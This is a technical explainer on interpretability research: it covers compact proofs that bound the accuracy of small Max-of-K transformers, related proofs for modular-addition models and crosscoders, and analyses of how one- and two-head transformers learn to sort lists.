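For the scores, the first K − 1 places can be ranked by how much attention position alone gives them. Suppose a smaller token sits between two copies of the maximum in this ranking. If swapping it with one copy raises the lead, swapping it with the other lowers it, so this order can't be the worst. (If a swap changes nothing, the tokens can trade places freely.) So in a worst order, all the copies of the maximum sit together at one end of the ranking. This leaves two orders to check, with the maximum in either the least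 or the most favoured places.

For the output logits, the computation assumes that all the attention goes to the position that most favors the wrong answer. The bound stays valid because a weighted average can't exceed its largest item, and it loosens only slightly because position barely affects the output logits in these models. Making the same assumption about tokens would give a bound of 0, because in the worst case all the attention would go to a wrong number.

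With a vocabulary of v numbers, there are on the order of v³K cases, and each needs a softmax over K tokens. The total computation therefore grows as v³K², and Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. For a fixed vocabulary, the computation grows only as K², whereas brute force takes v times as much computation for every added token.

### The bound and where accuracy is lost

For lists of four, the cubic proof gives an average lower bound on accuracy of 0.9531, with a standard deviation of 0.0087 between models. The proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, roughly four million times fewer than the estimate for brute force. The true accuracy averages 0.9992, so the proof leaves out about 770,000 lists that an average model answers correctly.

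Some of the loss comes from the counting rule that leaves out [9, 8, 5, 3], and some comes from a shortcut in handling wrong answers. Testing every wrong answer in every case would multiply the work by a fourth factor of 64. The computation therefore picks the worst wrong answer separately for the direct path and for each token the head attends to, and adds up the results. Suppose the worst wrong answer is 60 for the direct path, 30 for attention to a 49, and 12 for attention to the maximum. The computation treats all three effects as if they supported the same wrong answer. A code comment in the *Compact Proofs* slides (Gibson, Gross and colleagues, 2024) gives the computing budget as the reason for this shortcut. The averaging argument still holds because there is one contribution per token.

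Numbers close to the maximum are the most likely to fail such a test, because they keep enough attention to push up a wrong answer. A simple calculation shows how much accuracy this could cost. If the test failed for the number just below the maximum in every case, and passed for all other numbers, the proof would cover a share of (1 − 1/v)^(K−1) of all lists. The last column gives this share:

| List length K | Possible numbers | Brute-force operations | Cubic-proof operations | Average cubic bound | Share if only the next lower number fails |
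|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 0.954 |
| 5 | 64 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 0.941 | 0.939 |
| 10 | 64 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 0.914 | 0.868 |
| 10 | 128 | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 0.882 | 0.932 |
| 20 | 64 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 0.884 | 0.741 |

For lists of four and five, the two shares nearly agree. This suggests that the proof mainly fails to cover lists with the next lower number in a free place, although failures at other distances could add up to the same total. For lists of 10 and 20 numbers from 0 to 63, the bound is higher than the calculated share, so the proof must cover some lists with the next lower number in a free place. With 128 possible numbers, the bound is lower, so the proof must also fail for numbers further from the maximum.

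These bounds are poor estimates of accuracy. Running an average model on 10,000 random lists would give its accuracy to within about 0.0006, with 95% confidence. Filan raised sampling as the obvious alternative, and Gross gave two reasons to want a proof anyway. A proof covers rare cases that a sample would miss, and an automated system for explaining models can't succeed with an explanation that merely sounds right if it has to produce a proof.

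The proof works case by case, so it also identifies particular lists on which the model can't fail. If some lists matter more than others, the same computation can weight the cases differently and still give a valid bound on accuracy. The bound could be much lower if most of the weight falls on lists where other items are close to the largest.

The general argument applies to exact real numbers, but the computation and the model both use rounded floating-point numbers. A complete proof would also have to bound the rounding error, which Gross and colleagues leave to future work. They expect existing methods to be enough.

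### What the argument needs from the head

The general argument doesn't require larger numbers to get higher scores or the OV circuit to copy. A model without these properties would just get a low bound. Gross told Filan that the cubic proof relies on one insight, which is that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single token, so everything else counts as error. The method should therefore also work for other tasks in which a head retrieves one item from a list.

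The argument relies on the architecture. The sum over tokens exists because a token's score depends only on that token, its position and the last token, and because the output logits are a linear function of the head's output. With two heads there would be two softmax denominators, and multiplying by both would leave products of terms from pairs of tokens. The average over pure lists would then no longer equal the sum for the mixed list. A proof could still find the worst case for each head separately, but the bound would be looser.

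An MLP after the head would break the argument because its output on a mixture of inputs need not lie between its outputs on the separate inputs. Suppose one neuron pushes the output toward 9 when leaked attention goes mainly to 7s, and another does the same when leaked attention goes mainly to 5s. On [9, 7, 5, 3], the leaked attention is divided between the 7 and the 5, so both neurons might be inactive. The model could then get this list wrong even though it gets both pure lists right.

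The effect of layer normalisation depends on where it is applied. Before the head of a one-layer model, it would act on each token's vector separately, so the sum over tokens would still work. But the effects of token and position would no longer be separate, so the tables would need an entry for every combination of the two. After the head, normalisation would divide all the output logits by the same positive number without changing which is highest. But many versions also add a learned bias after the division. The size of the bias relative to the other terms would then depend on the whole list, so the plain sum would no longer work.

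In a second attention layer, the queries and keys would contain mixtures produced by the first layer. The score of a 7 could then depend on whether the list also contains a 5, so a test with 7s in all the free places would no longer show what a single 7 contributes to a mixed list. One open problem Gibson and colleagues list is that the computation needed for a proof grows exponentially with the number of layers. They propose starting with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

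## Shorter proofs and the accuracy they give up

The cubic proof checks combinations of three tokens: the maximum, the last token and one smaller token. This takes little compute with 64 possible numbers, but the work grows eightfold whenever the vocabulary doubles. Gross and colleagues therefore wrote 100 variants of a shorter proof that checks at most two tokens at a time, so the work grows roughly with the square of the vocabulary size. Where the third token would have mattered, the proof assumes the worst case, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee.

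### One worst case for all small tokens

A token far below the maximum gets so little attention that it hardly matters which token it is. The shorter proof sets a distance g and replaces all tokens at least g below the maximum with one imaginary worst-case token, which gets as much attention as any of them and pushes up a wrong answer as much as any of them could.

The check then needs only four quantities. A is the smallest weight that the maximum can have against such tokens, and D is the lead that full attention to the maximum would give the right answer. W is the largest lead that full attention to a small token could give a wrong answer, and S is the largest that the direct path could give one. Apart from small position effects, the model must be right if

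A · D > (1 − A) · W + S

The proof counts a list as an error if any token other than the maximum is less than g below it. With g = 3, it can cover [50, 47, 20, 3] but not [50, 48, 20, 3]. If the same g worked for every maximum, the proof would cover ((65 − g)/64)⁴ of all lists of four tokens, which is 94% for g = 2, 77% for g = 5 and 67% for g = 7.

In practice the distance can vary with the maximum, the last token and the number of smaller tokens. Finding the best distances can take longer than brute force, but the proof doesn't include the search and only has to check that the distances work. In the model studied closely, most of the distances needed are between 1 and 5. About 6.9% of lists violate them, which is roughly the share that would violate a distance of 2 used everywhere. The shorter proof can only establish larger distances. Its average bound over the 151 models is 0.702, which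 corresponds to a distance between 6 and 7.

### Averaging before assuming the worst

Much of the loss comes from adding up worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong answer is the sum of two parts. The direct path's part depends on the last token and the wrong answer, and the head's part depends on the maximum and the wrong answer. In this invented example, negative numbers favour the wrong answer:

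| | Wrong answer 10 | Wrong answer 20 | Wrong answer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path, last token 3 | 7 | 3 | −5 |
| Direct path, last token 5 | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Head, maximum 50 | −3 | 3 | 9 |
| Head, maximum 60 | −2 | 4 | 8 |

The smallest possible lead is 2, which occurs, for example, when the last token is 5, the maximum is 50 and the wrong answer is 10. Finding it requires checking all 12 combinations of a direct-path row, a head row and a column. With 64 values for each, there would be 262,144 combinations to check.

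Taking the smallest entry from each part separately takes less computation. The direct path's smallest entry is −5 and the head's is −3, which gives a bound of −8. But the −5 is for wrong answer 30 and the −3 is for wrong answer 10, so the two can't occur together.

The mean-plus-difference trick avoids most of this loss without going through all the combinations:

1. Average the direct path over the last tokens, which gives 6, 1 and −5.
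2. Add these averages to each head row and take the smallest sum, which is 3.
3. Find the furthest that any direct-path entry falls below its column's average. This is 2, for last token 5 and wrong answer 20.
4. Subtract it from the smallest sum, which gives a bound of 1.

The bound is valid for any table, but it is close to the true value only if the averaged rows are similar. Here, as in the trained models, the direct path depends much more on the wrong answer than on the last token. If the last token mattered more, the trick could give a worse bound than the method that needs less computation. Gross and colleagues use the trick to average over the last token in both the direct path and the attention on the maximum. Without it, the average bound falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

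### Replacing the score table by its largest component

A proof that uses only pairs of tokens still requires computing the 64 by 64 tables. The QK circuit's table is the product of four matrices: the query-side embeddings, Q, K and the key-side embeddings. Because this table is very close to rank one, the proof can compute its largest component exactly and just bound the size of the rest.

Attention depends only on score differences, so only differences within a row of the remainder matter. The row difference is a row's highest entry minus its lowest. If no row difference in the remainder exceeds r, the remainder can't reduce any score gap by more than r.

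The row-difference bound limits r without multiplying the matrices. For a row vector a and a matrix B,

row difference of aB ≤ |a₁| · (row difference of B's row 1) + |a₂| · (row difference of B's row 2) + …

Take a = (2, −1), and let B have the rows (3, 1, 2) and (0, 1, −1). Both rows have a difference of 2, so the bound is 2 · 2 + 1 · 2 = 6. The product aB is (6, 1, 5), with a row difference of 5. The bound is too high because it is computed for the worst case, where the extreme entries of the two rows line up to make the difference as large as possible.

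For many vectors, computing the bound takes far fewer operations than multiplying the matrices, because we compute the row differences of B only once. Multiplying an n by m matrix by an m by p matrix takes about nmp multiplications, while the bound takes a number of operations proportional to nm + mp.

The largest singular value σ₁ of the remainder also gives a bound on r. The difference between two entries of a row is the row's dot product with a vector that has one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the difference is at most √2 · σ₁. This bound is often looser, because σ₁ also reflects constant shifts of a whole row, which have no effect on attention.

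### Bounds for the 151 models

The table gives average bounds for lists of 4 and 20 numbers from 0 to 63. The operation counts and unexplained dimensions (explained below) are for lists of 4. A "quadratic" proof also avoids multiplying out the matrices that make up the named part.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Bound, lists of 4 | Bound, lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 0.953 | 0.884 |
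| Basic sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.702 | 0.561 |
| Same, without mean-plus-difference | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.349 | 0.486 |
| Low-rank QK circuit | 2²² | 2¹² | 0.675 | 0.547 |
| Same, singular values alone | 2²² | 2¹² | 0.284 | 0.431 |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.633 | 0.538 |
| Same, singular values alone | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.000003 | 0.0001 |
| Quadratic QK circuit | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 0.316 | 0.322 |
| Quadratic QK circuit and direct path | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.283 | 0.321 |

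The basic sub-cubic proof takes about a sixteenth of the cubic proof's operations, but the accuracy it guarantees is a quarter lower. For lists of 20, it takes about 2²⁴ operations instead of 2²⁹. Mean-plus-difference helps less on these longer lists, raising the bound only from 0.486 to 0.561.

Replacing the QK circuit with its low-rank part lowers the bound by less than 0.03 but doesn't make the proof shorter, because every proof in the table still requires multiplying out the OV circuit. That takes a number of operations proportional to v²d for v tokens and a head of width d. Until someone finds a shortcut for the OV circuit, simplifying the other parts saves little overall.

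Bounding the direct path by singular values alone gives an accuracy bound of 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. These are probably lists of four equal numbers, because attention can't pick a wrong number on such a list and the head correctly copies about 57 of the 64 possible numbers.

### Why small errors add up

The large drop from 0.675 to 0.316 comes from the remainder of the QK circuit. In the model studied closely, Gross and colleagues first removed the largest components from each of the four matrices. They then compared several ways to limit the row differences in the product of what was left. Here are their results, divided by √32 to convert them to scores, and then by this model's average score step of 1.22:

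| Method | Largest row difference, in scores | In score steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying all four matrices (true value) | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Row-difference bound, multiplying some matrices | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Largest singular value of each matrix separately | 7.6 | 6 |
| Row-difference bound, one matrix at a time | 17 | 14 |
| Frobenius norm of each matrix separately | 483 | 396 |

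The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It takes little compute, but here it gives an error limit of 483, while the scores for all 64 numbers span only about 78. A proof that allows for that much error can't show that the head scores any number higher than any other.

With an allowance of 14 steps, a token must be about 14 further below the maximum before the proof can treat it as harmless. Raising the required distance from between 6 and 7 to about 20 would reduce the share of lists covered from about 70% to 24%. This rough calculation accounts for most of the fall to 0.316.

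The limits grow so quickly because a worst-case proof has to assume that the errors reinforce one another. The direction in which one matrix's error is largest might be exactly the direction that the next matrix amplifies most, and so on through all four. This doesn't happen in the trained model, but proving that requires either multiplying the matrices or knowing of some structure in them that rules it out, and the remainders look like noise. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle to short proofs about neural networks. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't reinforce one another.

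The worst-case bound greatly overestimates the size of the four remainders' product. Their Frobenius norms multiply to 1,932, but the norm of their product is only about 12. This is close to what random matrices would give. If the entries were independent random numbers, each of the three multiplications across 32 dimensions would typically reduce the norm by a factor of √32 relative to the bound, giving about 10.7.

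Gross and colleagues suggest that future work replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones, which estimate what typically happens. They cite work by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu on the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until there is evidence of a connection. The modular-addition and crosscoder studies described below still use worst-case bounds.

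In one check of such an estimate, they filled the four remainders with random values drawn from the same distributions and multiplied them. Before division by √32, the largest row difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with just under 1.85 in the trained model. The random estimate is about 30% too low, but far closer than the 97 from applying the row-difference bound one matrix at a time. The true value is four standard deviations above the random average, so the remainders aren't pure noise. The errors are larger when the query and key tokens are both large numbers. Gross and colleagues think this may be because a large maximum usually has more room between it and the next number, so noise there does less harm. An estimate that missed a stronger pattern of this kind could be badly wrong, and unlike with a proof, nothing would reveal the error.

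### Do better explanations give better proofs?

Gross and colleagues argue that shorter proofs both need and provide more understanding of how a model works. To test this, they count a proof's unexplained dimensions, the numbers it must take from the model case by case because nothing in the proof explains how they arise. Brute force treats the model as a table of 64 output logits for each of 64⁴ lists, so it has 64⁵ (2³⁰) unexplained dimensions. The cubic proof uses the fact that the QK circuit, the OV circuit, the direct path and two small position tables determine every output, so it needs only their entries, about 12,800 in all.

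Over this range, proofs that leave far fewer dimensions unexplained also take far fewer operations. The pattern is much weaker among the sub-cubic proofs. The low-rank QK proof leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the basic one but takes slightly more operations. Part of the overall relationship holds by construction, because going through fewer table entries takes less computation.

The OV circuit provides some independent support, because its copying is still unexplained and it is also the part Gross and colleagues could not shorten. The evidence that proofs provide understanding is weaker. For example, Gross and colleagues could replace every row of the direct path with the average row with little effect on the bound, which implies that the last token hardly affects the direct path. A heatmap of the table already suggested this, and they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively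 new insights.

Their other claim is that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. The explanation that the QK circuit has rank one is more faithful when the first singular value is larger relative to the second. For proofs that limit the remainder by its largest singular value, this ratio accounts for 41% of the variation between models in the bound relative to true accuracy (R² = 0.41). With other list lengths and vocabularies, R² ranges from 0.22 to 0.42. The effect is small, since a ratio one standard deviation higher goes with a bound about 0.026 higher. Such a link is also expected, because these proofs subtract an allowance that grows with the second singular value.

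When all the proofs are pooled, bounds are lower for those that use more understanding, the reverse of the trend within each group. Gross and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox. Proofs that use more understanding are usually more compressed, and compression loses information even when the explanation is good.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this approach, called compact proofs, as a way to assess how accurate and how simple an explanation is. A high bound is good evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that nobody has found an efficient way to verify it. For example, in the model studied closely, the remainder left out of the low-rank description of the QK circuit changes score differences by at most about a third of a score step, so the description is very accurate. Yet the average bound falls to 0.316 when the proof is not allowed to multiply out the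 matrices.

### Compact proofs for other models

The Max-of-K models have no MLP, and the argument behind their proofs would fail if they had one. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for a short proof about an MLP. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Attention in these models is fixed at one half on each number, so an MLP with 512 neurons has to do the nonlinear computation.

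The models represent each number by cosines and sines at a few frequencies. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons work mainly at one frequency k and have their own phase φ, a shift of the wave. The neuron applies ReLU to a cosine with phase φ, and its effect on the output logits follows another cosine with phase 2φ. The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

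∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer and φ runs over a full circle. The result is largest when c is the right answer, a + b modulo 59. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve.

This explanation leads to a short proof. Separating out the linear half of ReLU, which is easy to handle exactly, leaves a curve with a slope of at most 2. The curve's height can therefore differ from a neuron's rectangle by at most twice the distance from that neuron's phase. Adding up these errors takes one pass over the neurons, and the result holds for every pair of inputs.

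In the main model, the proven bounds on the relative error ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 across four frequencies, while the true errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. Any bound below 1 gives some information. Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 models and calculated bounds for the 100 in which every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. The measured errors were all below 0.1 in 82% of the combinations of model and frequency. For those combinations, the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound.

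These figures concern the MLP's approximation of the integral and don't guarantee the model's accuracy. They are loose for much the same reason as the Max-of-K bounds. The sum is too large where the rectangles overlap and too small where they leave gaps. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to calculate by how much. Their work supports the claim that looking for shorter proofs can improve understanding, since earlier studies had described what this MLP computes without explaining how.

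In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to networks that combine two elements of a group, a task that includes modular addition. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, they showed that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound for the same length of proof. This tests the link between explanations and bounds more directly than comparing Max-of-K models with different singular values, because it changes the explanation.

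*Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof, so that each proof doesn't have to be written by hand. A crosscoder is a separately trained network that reconstructs a model's activations at many layers from one shared list of features. The procedure could in principle apply to any model that has a crosscoder.

The proof bounds the error layer by layer. The error after each layer is at most the previous error multiplied by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference, plus the new error the layer adds. If each layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.1, the bound grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 over four layers, even when the true errors mostly cancel.

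Interactions between features add to the error in each MLP layer, because the procedure approximates each neuron's input by its largest feature and treats the others as error. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories, the largest feature made up only 30% of the total size of a neuron's features on average. Adding a training penalty to the crosscoder raised this share to 80%, but it also increased reconstruction loss by 20%.

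The resulting bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. The study gives an explicit formula for the interaction error only in MLP layers. It gives an initial decomposition for attention and does not yet analyse layer normalisation.

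## Trained heads that sort lists

A Max-of-K model outputs one number per list, while a sorting model has to output every item in order. Most trained sorting models write the numbers one at a time, from smallest to largest. The query comes from the last number written, and the head attends to the smallest number larger than it and copies that number. The OV circuit can copy as it does in Max-of-K, but the attention scores now have to change sharply along the diagonal, where the query and key numbers are equal, to separate each query from the larger numbers.

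### Writing the next larger number

Suppose the list is [7, 5, 12, 3], followed by a separator token that marks where the sorted list begins. Let a number k score 17 − k if it is above the query and −k if it isn't. The separator counts as lower than every number when it makes the query, and it gets no attention itself. The head then divides its attention like this:

| Last token | Weight on 3 | Weight on 5 | Weight on 7 | Weight on 12 | Next number |
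|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.0001 | 3 |
| 3 | under 0.0001 | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.0008 | 5 |
| 5 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.0007 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.999 | 12 |

The head can also attend to the numbers already written, so each weight covers every available copy of a number. After the second step, for example, the available tokens are 7, 5, 12, 3, the separator, 3 and 5. No written number is larger than the last one, so the same cut excludes both the written numbers and their originals in the input, and the model needs no other record of which numbers it has used.

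Leaked attention is highest in the first two rows, where the next candidate is only 2 away. As in Max-of-K, the leak does no harm if all the numbers are distinct and the head copies evenly. Skipping a number is more serious. If the model wrote 7 straight after 3, no later query would attend to a number below 7, and the output would be 3, 7, 12.

### The models of 2023

Several people found this algorithm in trained models within a year. In January 2023, Mateusz Bagiński and Gabin Kolly entered *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* in a research sprint. They trained a one-layer, attention-only transformer to sort lists without repeats, and its head attended to tokens in the unsorted list that were greater than the current one, most strongly to those closest in value. The pattern was clearest with a single head, and models with more heads developed more complex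 algorithms.

In the same month, Qi and Zhong trained three models at a four-day bootcamp. Each had one layer, one head, a width of 56 and about 15,000 parameters, with no MLP or normalisation. Two used a causal mask and produced the sorted list one number at a time. The third was bidirectional, so every position could attend to the whole input, and it produced the whole sorted list at once.

| Lists | Attention | Average loss | Lists sorted correctly |
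|---|---|---|---|
| 10 distinct numbers from 0 to 14 | Causal | 0.0006 | All 3,003 possible sets of numbers |
| 10 numbers from 0 to 9, repeats allowed | Causal | 0.015 | 98.6% of random lists, 96.8% of hard ones |
| 1 to 10 numbers from 0 to 9, repeats allowed | Bidirectional | 0.0003 | 100% at first, then two failures found among a million more |

The items in a hard list all come from a small random set of digits, so many repeat. Qi and Zhong added such lists to the training data after an early causal model did badly on inputs like five 0s and five 1s.

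The model for distinct numbers implements the algorithm in the trace. Its head attends to numbers above the query, generally more to the smaller ones, and the largest entries of its OV circuit lie on the diagonal. However, for a query q, the head attends more to q itself than to q + 6, even though q + 6 can be the right answer. Each list contains 10 of 15 possible numbers, so only nine sorted lists have a jump of 6, and the training data probably included all nine. The model got them right, but its highest loss was on a reordering of one of them, [0, 6, 7, …, 14].

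In October 2023, Callum McDougall published a trained sorting model as a puzzle. The model had one layer with two heads and sorted ten distinct numbers from 0 to 50. According to the solution, both heads look for the next larger number, but one covers only numbers from about 28 to 37, while the other covers most of the rest.

When three numbers x < y < z are close together, the head often attends more to z than to y, yet the model still writes y after x. The OV circuit corrects the mistake because attending to a number also slightly raises the output logits of the numbers just below it and slightly lowers those of the numbers just above. Suppose, with invented figures, that full attention to a number adds 10 to its own output logit, 4 to the one below and −2 to the one above. If y gets 45% of the attention and z gets 55%, y's logit rises by 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 4 = 6.7 and z's by 0.55 × 10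 − 0.45 × 2 = 4.6, so the answer margin is positive even though z has the highest attention score.

McDougall's model did worst on lists with large jumps between neighbours, which are rare in random training data. Qi and Zhong's model also had its highest loss on such lists, so a sorting head can fail even where the leak should be smallest.

### Sorting with nearly uniform attention

Repeated numbers break the simple algorithm. After writing the first 3 in [3, 3, 10], the model should write another 3, but the head attends only to numbers above 3. Qi and Zhong describe a fix that uses the position. The model repeats the last number unless there are enough larger numbers to fill the remaining places. After the first 3, two places remain and only one number is larger, so the model writes 3 again. One place then remains, so it writes 10.

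The bidirectional model solves the problem differently, without sharp attention. Number the places of the sorted list from k = 0. For each candidate answer x, every item a in the list contributes min(0, a − x), a curve that stays at 0 up to a and then falls by 1 with each number. Let f(x) be the sum of these curves. The item in place k is the x that maximises

f_k(x) = f(x) + (k + ½)x

For the list [3, 10], Qi and Zhong's example, the values are:

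| Candidate x | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve for item 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −7 | −9 |
| Curve for item 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum f(x) | 0 | 0 | −2 | −7 | −11 |
| Place 0: f(x) + 0.5x | 0 | **1.5** | 0.5 | −2 | −5 |
| Place 1: f(x) + 1.5x | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | **8** | 7 |

The peak is at 3 for place 0 and at 10 for place 1. In general, the peak is at the item that belongs in place k. Moving from a candidate x to x + 1 changes f_k by k + ½ − c(x), where c(x) is the number of items no larger than x. The ½ prevents ties by keeping this change from being zero. So f_k rises as long as c(x) is at most k, and it starts to fall when x reaches the item that belongs in place k.

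Repeated items need no special treatment because each copy adds its own curve. In [3, 3, 10], two items are at or below 3. For place 1, the step from 3 to 4 is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the answer is 3. For place 2, the same step is 2.5 − 2 = +0.5, and the total keeps rising until 10.

A single head can do all of this. It adds up the curves, which are stored in the OV circuit with one row for each number, by attending equally to every item. It adds the tilt by attending to a token at the start of the sequence, which raises larger answers more. The query's position determines how much attention that token gets.

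Qi and Zhong found each of these parts in the trained model. The OV rows are roughly piecewise linear and peak at their own number, as predicted once a multiple of x is added. The head attends almost equally to numbers from 0 to 8, and its attention to the start token, relative to these numbers, rises almost linearly with the place. The head attends less to 9, but the curve for 9 is 0 for every possible answer, so leaving it out doesn't affect the result. At place 0, the head departs from the algorithm and attends more to smaller numbers.

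This algorithm depends on sharp output logits rather than sharp attention. The correct answer can lead its neighbour by as little as half the drop in a single curve, and softmax then divides the sum by the number of items plus the start token's share. For ten items, this reduces the smallest lead to less than a twentieth of that drop.

The lists that failed fit this picture. Each of the four examples that Qi and Zhong give contains only two distinct numbers, and each model went wrong right at the change from one to the other:

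| Model | Input | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | One 0 and seven 9s | 5 in place of the first 9 |
| Bidirectional | Two 8s and eight 9s | 9 in place of the second 8 |
| Causal | Five 1s and five 9s | 8 in place of the first 9 |
| Causal | Six 8s and four 9s | 8 in place of the first 9 |

At these places the total changes by only half a unit for each number between the two items, so a small error in the curves can move the peak. Qi and Zhong suggest that more training on lists with exactly two distinct numbers would probably remove the two bidirectional failures.

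A model can also use graded attention to sort by swapping neighbours. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model for a Simple Sorting Task*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained 475 one-head models by reinforcement learning to choose one adjacent swap at a time. Attention from the last position roughly ranked the whole list. In lists of six, this ranking put about 87% of pairs in the right order once the embeddings had about 30 dimensions. Accurate models chose the swap at the largest jump in this ranking about 76% of the time, and at one of the two largest jumps more than 92% of the time.

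### Why mixing the two algorithms did worse

The causal model for lists with repeats had a much higher loss than the bidirectional one, although its task was easier because its lists always had ten items and it could use the numbers it had already written. Qi and Zhong think it combined both algorithms. Its attention was nearly equal for numbers from 0 to 4, as the curves require, while its scores for numbers from 5 to 9 partly showed the cut at the diagonal.

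These two patterns don't work well together, because the sum of curves is correct only if every item counts equally, and the cut removes items at or below the query. Qi and Zhong suggest that the next-larger algorithm is easier to start learning but harder to get right when items repeat. The cut did appear early in training, and the head later moved only part of the way towards equal attention.

To test this explanation, Qi and Zhong gave the head the same query whatever number came last, so that it could not look for the next larger one. The loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003 and accuracy reached 100%, which is good evidence that access to the last number was the problem. They are still not certain that the original model mixed the algorithms in the way they describe.

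Training and size also partly explain the poor result. Limiting how much any single prediction could add to the loss raised accuracy from 98.6% to 99.5% on random lists and from 96.8% to 97.1% on hard ones. With a width of 300 and the same limit, Qi and Zhong found no failures.

### How two heads divide the numbers

McDougall's puzzle model has two attention heads, although one is enough for the task. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, retrained it many times to learn how the heads come to divide the work. They tracked the loss and the local learning coefficient, which estimates a model's complexity from the region of low loss around its weights. A broader region indicates a simpler solution.

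The standard model, with heads of width 48, went through three stages:

1. In the first hundred or so steps, the loss fell steeply, the estimated complexity rose, and a diagonal began to form in both OV circuits.
2. Loss and complexity then levelled off. Both heads copied numbers, and their ranges overlapped.
3. The heads divided the numbers into separate blocks, so that each number had one head to copy it. The loss fell a little further, and so did the complexity.

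This division also forms without weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The model trained without it had less distinct blocks, but its complexity still fell as they formed, and it reached the lowest loss of all the models. Urdshals and Urdshals take this as evidence that training tends towards simpler solutions even without a penalty that encourages them.

A different arrangement appeared when the researchers removed many of the widely spaced lists from the training data, which reduced the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list from 4.7 to 2.2. At first the two heads split the numbers into blocks between them, but one head's blocks kept shrinking until its OV diagonal was negative over the whole range. This head attends to the same tokens as the other and lowers the output logits that the other raises. They call this copy suppression, after a similar mechanism in GPT-2.

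When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the suppressing head's output with its average, accuracy stayed the same, but the loss rose slightly and the predictions became less confident. So although the head works against the right answer, it makes a small correction that happens to increase confidence overall. This is only loosely comparable to GPT-2, where suppression usually reduces overconfidence and the suppressing head comes in a later layer than the copying heads.

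### The effect of spacing

The spacing between numbers in the list determines how steeply the scores have to fall above the diagonal. If a list contains 10, 12 and 15, the last number written is 10, and the scores fall by s per number, then 12 scores 3s higher than 15. In a more crowded list, the next two candidates may be only 1 apart, so s has to be three times as large to give the same difference in score.

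Urdshals and Urdshals propose that small blocks make this possible, because a score can fall more steeply over a short range than over a long one. They measured the slope relative to the overall size of the QK entries and multiplied it by the average spacing. The product stayed near 0.5 while the spacing varied by about a factor of ten. Block size grew with the spacing, as the explanation predicts. But they didn't change the slopes directly to see whether the preferred spacing would change too, so the evidence is a correlation across training sets.

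The variation in spacing also matters. With an average of about 5, low variance left one head almost switched off, higher variance led to copy suppression, and the highest led to separate blocks:

| Training lists | Average spacing | Variance | What the two heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, spacings 2 to 11 | 5.1 | 6.8 | One head sorts |
| 10 items, spacings 2 to 12 | 5.1 | 7.6 | Copy suppression |
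| 10 items, spacings 2 to 19 | 5.2 | 10.5 | Copy suppression |
| 10 items, spacings 2 to 21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | Separate blocks |
| 10 items, wide lists removed | 2.4 | 2.7 | Copy suppression |
| 22 items, drawn at random | 2.3 | 2.6 | Separate blocks |

Average and variance can't be the whole explanation, since the last two rows have nearly the same values for both but different outcomes. Those rows differ in list length and in the shape of the distribution. Urdshals and Urdshals also expect the thresholds to depend on the strength of weight decay, which they didn't vary systematically.

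Spacing also affects errors. In the standard model, the parts of the score tables that handle large jumps were together used for less than 1% of predictions. Average loss on those predictions was between 0.30 and 0.62, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 elsewhere, and the scores in those parts didn't always fall as the numbers rose. McDougall's solution had already identified this weakness.

### A second layer that narrows the search

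Heads in successive layers can divide the work in another way, because the later head can use the earlier one's output. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of distinct numbers, usually 16 per list. Each layer had one head and one MLP, and the models had no position encodings.

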